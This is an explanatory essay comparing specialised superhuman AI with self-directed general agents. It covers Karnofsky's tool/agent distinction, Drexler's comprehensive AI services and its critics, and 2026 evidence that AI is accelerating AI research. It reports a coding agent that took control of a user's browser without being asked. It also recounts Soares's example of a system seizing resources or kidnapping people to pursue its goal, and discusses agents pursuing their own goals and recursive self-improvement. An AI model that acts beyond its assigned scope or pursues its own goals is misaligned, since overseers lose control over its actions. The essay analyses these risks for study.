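# Specialised Superhuman AI and Self-Directed General Agents as Paths to Transformative AI

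## What separates a specialised superhuman system from a self-directed general agent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as playing chess or writing a program. Some AI systems, which researchers call narrow or specialised, do one kind of work far better than any living person. General systems can do, or quickly learn, most kinds of cognitive work, and many can also act to bring about a result by running programs, sending messages and using websites.

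Writers on the future of AI disagree about which kind of AI will change the world most. In one picture, people stay in charge of specialised systems that outdo any human at particular jobs. In the other, the decisive system is a self-directed general agent, which can do most kinds of cognitive work, acts without supervision, and pursues goals of its own beyond those people assigned to it. Such an agent is still hypothetical. The leading systems at the end of 2026 match neither picture, because they are general and can work alone for long stretches, but mostly on jobs people give them.

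Both pictures concern "transformative" AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines this as AI that brings on a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be at the centre of a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

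Neither definition requires a single system that can do everything. Karnofsky wanted the term to include AI whose impact comes from a few fields in which it beats people, so the definition does not settle the argument in favour of general systems, though it requires a very large impact from any system. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that most people who met the definition took it to mean a much smaller change, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". His charts of six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history show a much larger change after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that AI described as "transformative" in a milder sense,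 because it reorganises companies or lets a government watch its citizens more closely, falls far short of this standard.

### Four properties

Phrases like "narrow tool" and "superintelligent agent" conflate four properties that can vary separately: how well a system performs, how many kinds of task it can do, how far it acts without a person's approval, and whether its goals are its own. Even careful definitions tend to combine several of them. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for building controllable tools instead of autonomous general systems. He defines full artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. This definition includes ability, breadth and autonomy, but does not specify whether the system's goals are its own.

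Ability and breadth are the easiest to distinguish, because machines have been superhuman at single tasks for decades. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the board games Go and shogi, along with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that only predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, but does so more accurately than the most capable scientists. Morris and colleagues put ability and breadth on a grid, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. Its rows run from level 0, no AI, to level 5, better than 100% of humans, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish are at level 5 in the narrow column, while the general column had no entry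 at that level in 2024.

Autonomy should be measured separately from ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a scale of autonomy adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as a person dictates. Around the middle, it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at the highest level it performs every task without oversight. In one of the paper's examples, a financial program that recommends trades may be just as skilled as one that executes them, but the second can move millions of dollars before anyone reviews the trades.

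The remaining property is the source of a system's goals, which existing scales handle worst. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate "goal complexity", from a single simple aim up to many subgoals that an agent must balance and put in order. They include the ability to generate its own goal structures only at the highest level. The scale therefore combines how difficult a goal is with who chose it, even though an agent could manage a very complicated project that someone else chose, and a fairly simple program could choose its own trivial aims.

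### Tools and agents

Karnofsky distinguished between reporting and acting well before he defined transformative AI. In a conversation and emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed whether a very capable system would have to act in the world at all. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer, feared that it would be hard to keep such a system free of side effects. Karnofsky answered with the example of Google Maps, which finds a route to the user's destination and shows it on a map. The program recalculates if the user dislikes a road or wants to go somewhere else, but it does not drive the car. He thought a far more capable system could work the same way, and he sketched it as a two-line program in which one line predicts the result of a hypothetical action and the other prints the prediction.

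He made the case publicly a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The relevant passage, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions that share a first step:

- **Both:** from a fixed set of data *D*, calculate the action *A* that would score highest on some measure *P*.
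- **Tool:** report *A* in a form the user can follow, with its likely consequences and other options that score well.
- **Agent:** carry out *A*.

All of the calculation happens in the shared step, so a tool can be as capable as the matching agent. It can also be as broad. Karnofsky was arguing for a "tool-AGI", a general system that only ever reports, so "tool" should not be used to mean "specialised". Agents can also be specialised, like a driverless taxi, which does one job and acts continually while doing it. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in almost any software. His example was Watson, the IBM computer that answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute disputed the proposal in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*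 the same year.

The agents of 2026 don't fit the two-step scheme neatly. A coding agent picks an action, carries it out, reads the result and picks the next, so calculation and execution alternate many times within a single job. Where it falls between tool and agent depends partly on a setting. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user by default to approve each action, which makes every step rather like Karnofsky's tool, but the user can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, because they had moved from checking each action in advance to watching and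 stepping in.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Karnofsky draws a sharp line between programs that stop at a report and programs that go on to act. Systems that act differ greatly in how persistently and inventively they bring about a result. Grace (2022) described these differences as something like a spectrum in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence.

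A thermostat is at one end of the spectrum. A slightly better thermostat has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and an even better one also controls the windows. A system much further along takes any well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It upgrades the house, buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire. A utility maximiser is at the far end. A utility function *U* gives every possible outcome a number, and a utility maximiser always takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility. This is the sum of *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability it assigns to outcome *o* if it takes that action.

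No physical system can be a true maximiser, because the computation is intractable. Grace therefore uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards goals without being a true maximiser, including people. Her more useful category is the "weak pseudo-agent", a system that makes some outcome much more likely but does not search for new ways to reach it or alter itself to pursue it more consistently. She imagines a household robot built from an enormous number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules it might tidy a house reliably, but it is unlikely to find a strange new way to do so, or to cope in a building its rules do not cover. A stronger pseudo-agent would adapt better when circumstances change.

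Grace guessed in 2022 that the machine-learning systems of the time were closer to the robot with its rules, but that guess is now dated. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noticed an unwanted scrollbar in a program he was writing. He gave a screenshot to Claude Code, running the model Claude Fable 5, told it to look for the cause in the other software his program relied on, and walked away. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) reports that he returned to find the agent opening a window in his own Firefox browser and navigating to the faulty dialog box. He had not told it to control a browser and had not thought it could. It then opened a test page in Safari and ran a short script to find that window on his screen. This is one anecdote, but Grace's definition of a weak pseudo-agent rules out this kind of behaviour.

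It is also far from a mining empire. The goal was small, and its horizon (how far ahead a goal or plan reaches) was the next few minutes. Grace gives the related example of a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game, and so has no reason to use that time gathering resources for better chess later. A system can be very inventive in pursuing a goal and still have no use for more power than the goal requires, if the goal ends soon enough.

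### Assigned goals and a system's own

Willison's agent chose its own methods for a task that Willison had chosen. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) found that this is still the usual arrangement. A passenger gives a driverless car its destination, or an engineer gives a coding agent its task, and the system forms its own subgoals and plans. The paper points out that the idea of agency doesn't require someone else to set the end goal. People and other animals form and revise their end goals as well as their plans.

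Definitions of "agent" have long differed on whether an agent must pursue its own goals. Among those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, one from 1997 requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while another from 1999 requires only that it meet its "design objectives". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the field still has no standard definition. It quotes OpenAI's current wording, which describes systems that accomplish tasks "on your behalf". An agent with purely personal aims would hardly fit that description.

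Some recent systems are close to the boundary between specialised systems and self-directed agents. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent, built on a large language model, that generates a goal before it starts work. If the user supplies a task, the agent may refine or replace it, and if the user supplies none, the agent is instructed to propose one. *PEPA* (2026) describes a robot agent that goes further. Each day a language model reviews the robot's memories, compares the day's events with a personality the user specified, and writes new goals for the next day. It also rewrites the reward function that helps guide the robot's decisions.

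It seems better to describe those goals as indirectly assigned. They are the system's own in the sense that no person wrote them, but a person wrote the instruction or personality they follow from, and a different personality would yield different goals. An agent would be more clearly self-directed if it kept to a goal after the people responsible for it had withdrawn the instruction behind it. The difference between assigned and self-directed goals may become harder to see as agents run for longer. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers from November, describes agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. Such an agent may be following an instruction given weeks earlier, and much of what it does on a given day will not be a response to any recent request.

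### Six systems side by side

The table lists five existing kinds of system and the hypothetical one. The entries are rough, and the chat model listed has no access to outside tools.

| System | Level of ability | Breadth | Autonomy in acting | Whose goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above the best people | One game | Picks moves; a person can have it play them or only display them | The designers' (win the game) |
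| AlphaFold | Above the best scientists | One scientific task | None; returns a predicted structure | The designers' (predict accurately) |
| Route planner | Above most people | One everyday task | None; returns a route | The user's (a destination) |
| Chat model | Uneven, from poor to expert | Very broad | Little; affects the world through the people who read it | The user's, within limits the developer set |
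| Coding agent of 2026 | From competent to beyond the best people, depending on the task | Very broad | High; long chains of actions, often with a person able to step in | Mostly the user's, with subgoals the agent forms |
| Self-directed general agent (hypothetical) | At or above the best people | Most cognitive work | Full | Its own, beyond any that people assigned |

AlphaFold and the route planner differ from the hypothetical agent in at least three columns. The coding agent falls far short of it only in the last column.

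A general agent can work in many fields, so "coding agent" has become a misleading name for it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists work from testing before the models' release in November. The models helped engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In 30 hours, they also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A chess engine or protein model could attempt at most one of these tasks.

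The best evidence on autonomy and goals comes from records of use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). Each instruction set off around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred.

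The remaining 30% of planning decisions are not goals of Claude's own, because choosing an approach or deciding when a job is done is still part of doing what someone else wanted. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes that prompts, preset objectives and reward functions drive most current systems, which struggle to pursue self-directed objectives.

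However, the study probably understates how independently agents now work. It left out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, and its data stop before the Fable models that Willison and others used from June. Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy covered a wider range of uses because it looked at individual actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions, and the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

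### Which comparison matters

Discussions of superhuman AI often compare a machine with an unaided person. That comparison made sense for Deep Blue, because the rules of a chess match forbid the human player from using a computer, but almost no other important activity has such a rule. Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that in any given domain he expected a team of human and computer to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. Grace argues that the proper comparison is with humans who have state-of-the-art AI, as part of a wider case that people with tools might not fall far behind. She imagines an agent that makes art, which would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who had image generators.

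A self-directed general agent could run AlphaFold and Stockfish as readily as a person can, so it would not have to work out protein structures or chess moves with its own general abilities. Coding agents already call other software. People also have general agents that work on the goals they assign, and those may be nearly as capable as a self-directed one. The contest that matters is therefore between people with both kinds of system and an agent that may have all the same systems but needs no person to choose its goals or approve its actions.

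## Could specialised systems transform the world without such an agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued in detail that specialised systems could transform the world without such an agent. He described a future in which AI can do every kind of intellectual work, but no single system has to do all of it. He called this "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Examples include translating a text and supplying a self-driving car's planner with the positions of other cars. Large services use smaller ones, much as a company employs specialists.

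Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI can include a collection of specialised systems. It is less clear whether such systems could transform the world without people first building a single general one.

### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler's argument starts with a short deduction. Suppose that advances in AI gradually automate or speed up all human tasks. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so advances in AI will gradually automate or speed up those too. He expected this to work as a loop:

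1. Developers automate one research task at a time. By 2017, programs could already search for better neural-network designs and better training algorithms, although people had to define the range of options.
2. The results join a common stock of methods and components, from which developers build the next tools.
3. Those tools speed up later research, including research on how to automate the remaining tasks.
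4. People do less of the technical work and more of the work of describing what they want and judging the results.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1966 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined a single system that rewrites itself repeatedly. Drexler thought such an explosion was possible but saw no natural role in it for self-rewriting agents. Designing chips, inventing training algorithms and writing benchmarks are loosely connected jobs, and none requires competence at everything. A separate program could do each job, and AI as a whole would improve faster and faster even if no program altered itself. Human science has advanced in a similar way, through better instruments and methods, while human brains have stayed much the same.

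A small share of slow human work can greatly limit how fast the loop runs, even when the AI tools are very capable. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 20% at the old pace, a project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of its former time, so research goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI does 99% of the work at the same tenfold speed, research goes about nine times faster.

A collection of specialised systems also needs a way to handle tasks that none of them covers. Drexler pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering one region. A request goes to the nearest suitableservice. If it falls in a gap between tiles, it goes to a broader, slower service that builds a new service to cover the gap. He thought the matching could use the lists of numbers that neural networks already use to represent images, sentences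 and products. One algorithm of the time could find the 100 closest matches among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds. In this model, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection, including its ability to build new services.

### Learning and competence

Drexler wanted to separate two abilities that the word "intelligence" covers. A child seems intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert because he solves hard problems. The expert could still solve those problems brilliantly if a drug stopped him from forming new long-term memories. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities. A learning algorithm adjusts a network during training, and the finished network can then do its job without changing.

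Separating learning from action matters because the classic fear is of a system that grows more capable as it acts, and so becomes something its makers never tested. In Drexler's model, learning happens in a separate development process that pools data from many copies. A fleet of self-driving cars, for example, can gather millions of miles of experience in a day. Developers use it to train a new version, which they test and then send to every car. A superhuman translator built this way would not need to learn on the job, let alone redesign itself.

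Developers still release large models in roughly this way, as numbered versions with fixed contents. The line is less clear for agents that work for weeks. An agent that writes notes and reads them later can pick up new information and habits while its network stays the same, so testing the network before release covers less of what the agent may eventually do.

### What would a general agent add?

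When Drexler claimed that general agents "offer no compelling value", he meant single systems that modify themselves and pursue goals in the world. He had no objection to agents with limited tasks, such as a system that drives a car to a destination its passenger chose. Many researchers thought a self-modifying agent was almost inevitable, because any AI that could improve AI would tend to become one. Drexler's research loop is a reply to that argument. Others expected people to build such an agent for its unique abilities. He answered that people value AI for what it gets done, such as proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that a collection of systems able to build any service on request would do the same things.

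He also saw advantages in keeping the parts separate. Developers can test each part on its own, ask several independent systems for proposals, and have one system look for faults in another's work. Even so, he thought someone would probably build a self-modifying general agent unless others prevented it, and he hoped that by then people would have advanced services to help protect them.

A large enough collection of capable systems might behave like one agent anyway. People who expected this often relied on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Drexler pointed out that even a program that never acts, or acts only once, meets these conditions, so meeting them doesn't imply any far-reaching aim. The theorem also describes the choices of a single agent, and a group can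 be inconsistent even when each agent in it is consistent.

A group of rational AI services need not maximise anything as a group, as a standard voting puzzle shows. If three services rank three bridge designs as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then by two votes to one the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can match those preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

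The puzzle shows only that a collection of systems could avoid acting as one agent, not that it would. Drexler acknowledged that combinations of services could implement any agent, including a dangerous one, and he called the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "a real concern".

### A worked example from medicine

Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, fill the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler used the example to argue that nobody needs to give one system such a broad job. Biomedical research already consists of many kinds of work with different people in charge. The table follows Drexler's four groups. The last column, on where a single agent might help, is not from Drexler.

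| Part of the work | Separate tasks | Who directs them | What a single agent might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Develop techniques, run experiments, model biological systems | Scientists and project leaders | Links between results in distant fields |
| Research direction | Compare and review proposals, allocate money, manage projects | Funders and managers | A quick change of the whole programme after a surprising result |
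| Clinical practice | Diagnose, advise, choose and provide treatment | Patients, physicians and health services | Lessons from patients carried straight back to the laboratory |
| Oversight | Set rules, approve trials, hear objections | Regulators, legislatures and citizens' groups | Very little, since the work depends on independence |

To develop a new cancer drug, one service might model a tumour and suggest a protein to attack. Another would design molecules that might block the protein, and a third would predict which of them are toxic. Laboratory robots would test the best candidates while a critic service looked for errors in the results. A funding panel would then choose between this project and its rivals, a regulator would decide whether to allow a trial, and each patient would decide whether to join. The purpose of the whole effort is to cure cancer, but no service has that as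 its goal, and kidnapping people would not help a service design molecules.

Drexler added that human oversight is part of the job in medicine, because law and ethics require it for experiments on people. AI could make this oversight more effective by describing how a research plan is likely to affect people or by identifying the proposals most likely to worry them.

The example is persuasive about the individual tasks but weaker on coordination, where the table shows that a single agent has the most to offer. A surprising trial result may affect the tumour model, the choice of molecules and the budget at once, and a system that understands all three could respond better than several systems passing messages. That system would need breadth, and perhaps the ability to act, but not goals of its own. A general agent that carries out a research director's plan could do the coordinating, and neither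 Soares's example nor Drexler's reply covers that possibility in much detail.

### Can assembled parts keep up?

Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system, but he doubted that services would remain competitive once such a system existed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

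Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how an idea-understanding service would pass all that to an essay-writing service. He also noted that end-to-end training, in which one learning process shapes a whole system from input to output, was already beating systems made of hand-designed parts on fairly simple tasks. People don't know enough about how the best thinking works to specify its parts in advance. And if many services need the same basic abilities, it is more efficient to train those abilities once, in a single system that can learn new tasks quickly.

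Drexler had evidence that seems at first to point the other way. In a translation network from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands of small networks. The experts all began with the same design, but during training each came to specialise in odd features of grammar or meaning. He took this as a sign that even tasks that look indivisible benefit from a division of labour. However, the experts were all inside one network, and no person had assigned their roles or could easily describe them. Ngo accepted that kind of division but objected to requiring parts whose jobs people understand. He remarked that without that requirement, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service.

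Ngo also worried about the system that coordinates the rest. To combine services for unfamiliar tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and skill at planning, and it might have to carry out and monitor its plans over very long periods. If Ngo is right, the coordinator would come to resemble the general agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary, and it would already have a full set of superhuman tools. One reply is that the coordinator could also be built from limited services, but this again raises the question of whether such a system could compete.

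Alexander (2019), in a *Book Review* of Drexler's report, compared the services to machines. Engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun separately, while evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body. He was less sure that thinking can be divided this way. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, so people rely on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Minds also choose what to look at, which book to read and whose advice to seek. He wondered whether systems that make such choices would eventually outperform those that don't.

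By 2026 the answer looks like yes, at least in software. Coding agents decide which files to open and which tests to run, and Willison's even took control of his browser, but they make these choices to pursue goals that people set. Active exploration has proved very useful without requiring systems to choose their own goals, a combination that neither Drexler's supporters nor his critics emphasised in 2019.

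### How AI research speeds itself up in 2026

The most direct evidence on the research loop comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

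The evaluators' main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

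The cause is harder to establish than the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, because computing power for experiments also contributed. Researchers who have more ideas and write code faster need more computing power to run tests, so a company has good reason to buy more as its staff become more productive. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. If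 both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the growth. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%. With computing power fixed, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress.

The model also shows why a loop like Drexler's might run more slowly than the number of automated tasks suggests. AI can write an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes chips and time. Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for regulating the computing power used for research.

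Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. Kwa, of METR, inferred that researchers' overall output had more than doubled, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. One reader suggested that teams may be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

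METR's public case is weaker than the one its staff saw. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica also notes that the public figures come largely from tasks with clear answers. These tasks are close to the bounded tasks in Drexler's model, so the figures provide less evidence about the judgement needed to choose a research direction.

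Still, some well-informed people had expected a smaller acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Ryan Greenblatt, a close observer, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

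Anthropic's safety policy has a further threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

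### Which parts of the forecast held

Drexler's account of the loop has held up well. AI research is speeding up as ordinary work inside a company is gradually automated, and AI probably accounts for much of the speedup, even on Tadepalli's lower estimate. None of the evidence involves a system that set out to improve itself. People's work has also shifted as Drexler expected. In the coding sessions Anthropic studied, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the details to Claude.

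People may not choose the research directions for much longer. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If people stopped choosing the research directions, Drexler's loop would continue, but it would be much harder to tell whose goals it served.

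His forecast about specialisation has proved much less accurate. He wrote that for AI systems generality was "a challenge, not a default", and he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He also expected the pursuit of efficiency to remove abilities that a task didn't need, so that an efficient translation program wouldn't be able to plan a vehicle's route. But the leading models of 2026 work in fields as different as software and physics. Developers found it worthwhile to train one network on nearly everything, as Ngo's argument about shared abilities would suggest, and then apply it to particular jobs.

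The claim that general agents offer no compelling value should therefore be judged separately for two kinds of agent. Customers plainly want general systems that can act alone for hours. There is much less evidence that they want systems that pursue their own goals, and Drexler's argument was strongest against those. On present evidence, AI could transform research without a self-directed agent, but the systems doing so are not the specialised ones he described.

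Drexler wanted the systems that build AI to be separate from the products they build, and he relied on independent systems to propose, criticise and test. Claude is now both a product that Anthropic sells and a tool it uses to develop the next Claude, which weakens the safety of Drexler's scheme. Copies of one model can take all three roles, but they are likely to share the same blind spots, so an independent check has to come from people or from a model with a different history.

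## Do general systems overtake specialised ones at their own tasks?

Drexler's forecast about specialisation has been more accurate in some fields than in others. General models have overtaken specialised ones in mathematics and now compete closely with them at controlling robots. The best systems for predicting protein structures, playing chess and forecasting the weather are still specialised.

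### Breadth and focus

Training one system on many tasks can make it better at each of them, which researchers call transfer. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, contains a likely example. Among 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually controlled robots better too, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). The link is fairly direct, because these models control a robot by writing code. Training on many tasks also helps with tasks that have few examples of their own, and it lets a developer spread the cost of one very large training run over thousands of uses.

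Specialised systems have different advantages. A small network that does one job is cheaper and faster to run. Some fields have data that exist nowhere else, and a few have an exact simulator. In chess, for instance, a program can play itself millions of times at almost no cost, and the rules determine exactly who won each game.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make the fullest recent case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. They add that a system with a fixed budget of energy and computing power can devote more to each task if it covers fewer. Training on many tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's limited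 capacity or pull its settings in opposite directions.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks. It averages over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern for any method to find. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, such as language, arithmetic and objects moving through space, so one method could be good at many of them. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but it can't show whether one model should handle both medicine and law. Negative transfer is a more practical worry, and only tests can show how much it matters in a given field.

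### Mathematics

Specialised systems were clearly ahead in 2024. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two of them, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems in that year's contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and AlphaProof then wrote its proofs in Lean.

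A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reached the gold-medal standard with Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general model that spends longer on each problem. It solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points compared with 28 the year before, and worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. However, it was not a purely general system, because the company had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems.

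By September 2026 no such adjustment seemed necessary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new general model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The model also set records for using a computer and browsing the web.

The clearest case is the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found a grid with about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) such pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could have substantially more pairs. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1 +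 δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

OpenAI says this was a general-purpose reasoning model, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built it into a program that searches through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős's problems that the company tried the model on. The proof also shows how breadth can help, because its main ideas come from algebraic number theory, a field most people would not expect to be relevant to points in a plane.

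A model is called general-purpose because of what it can do, even if mathematics was a large part of its training. Developers train general models on a great deal of mathematics because a computer can often check the answers. General models are also stronger in some areas than others. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but 164 on the matching index for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

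Mathematics may have been an easy field for general models to take over. Much of it is already in books and papers, and anyone can use Lean, so a specialised developer has few resources that a general one lacks.

### Proteins, chess and weather

Protein structure is different, because the most useful data are not in ordinary text. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and from large databases of related proteins. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across species, they are probably close in the folded shape, and AlphaFold's network has parts designed to use this clue. Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold an archetypal example of what focus can achieve. They accept that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build such systems, but they expect such systems to keep benefiting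 from training on proteins alone.

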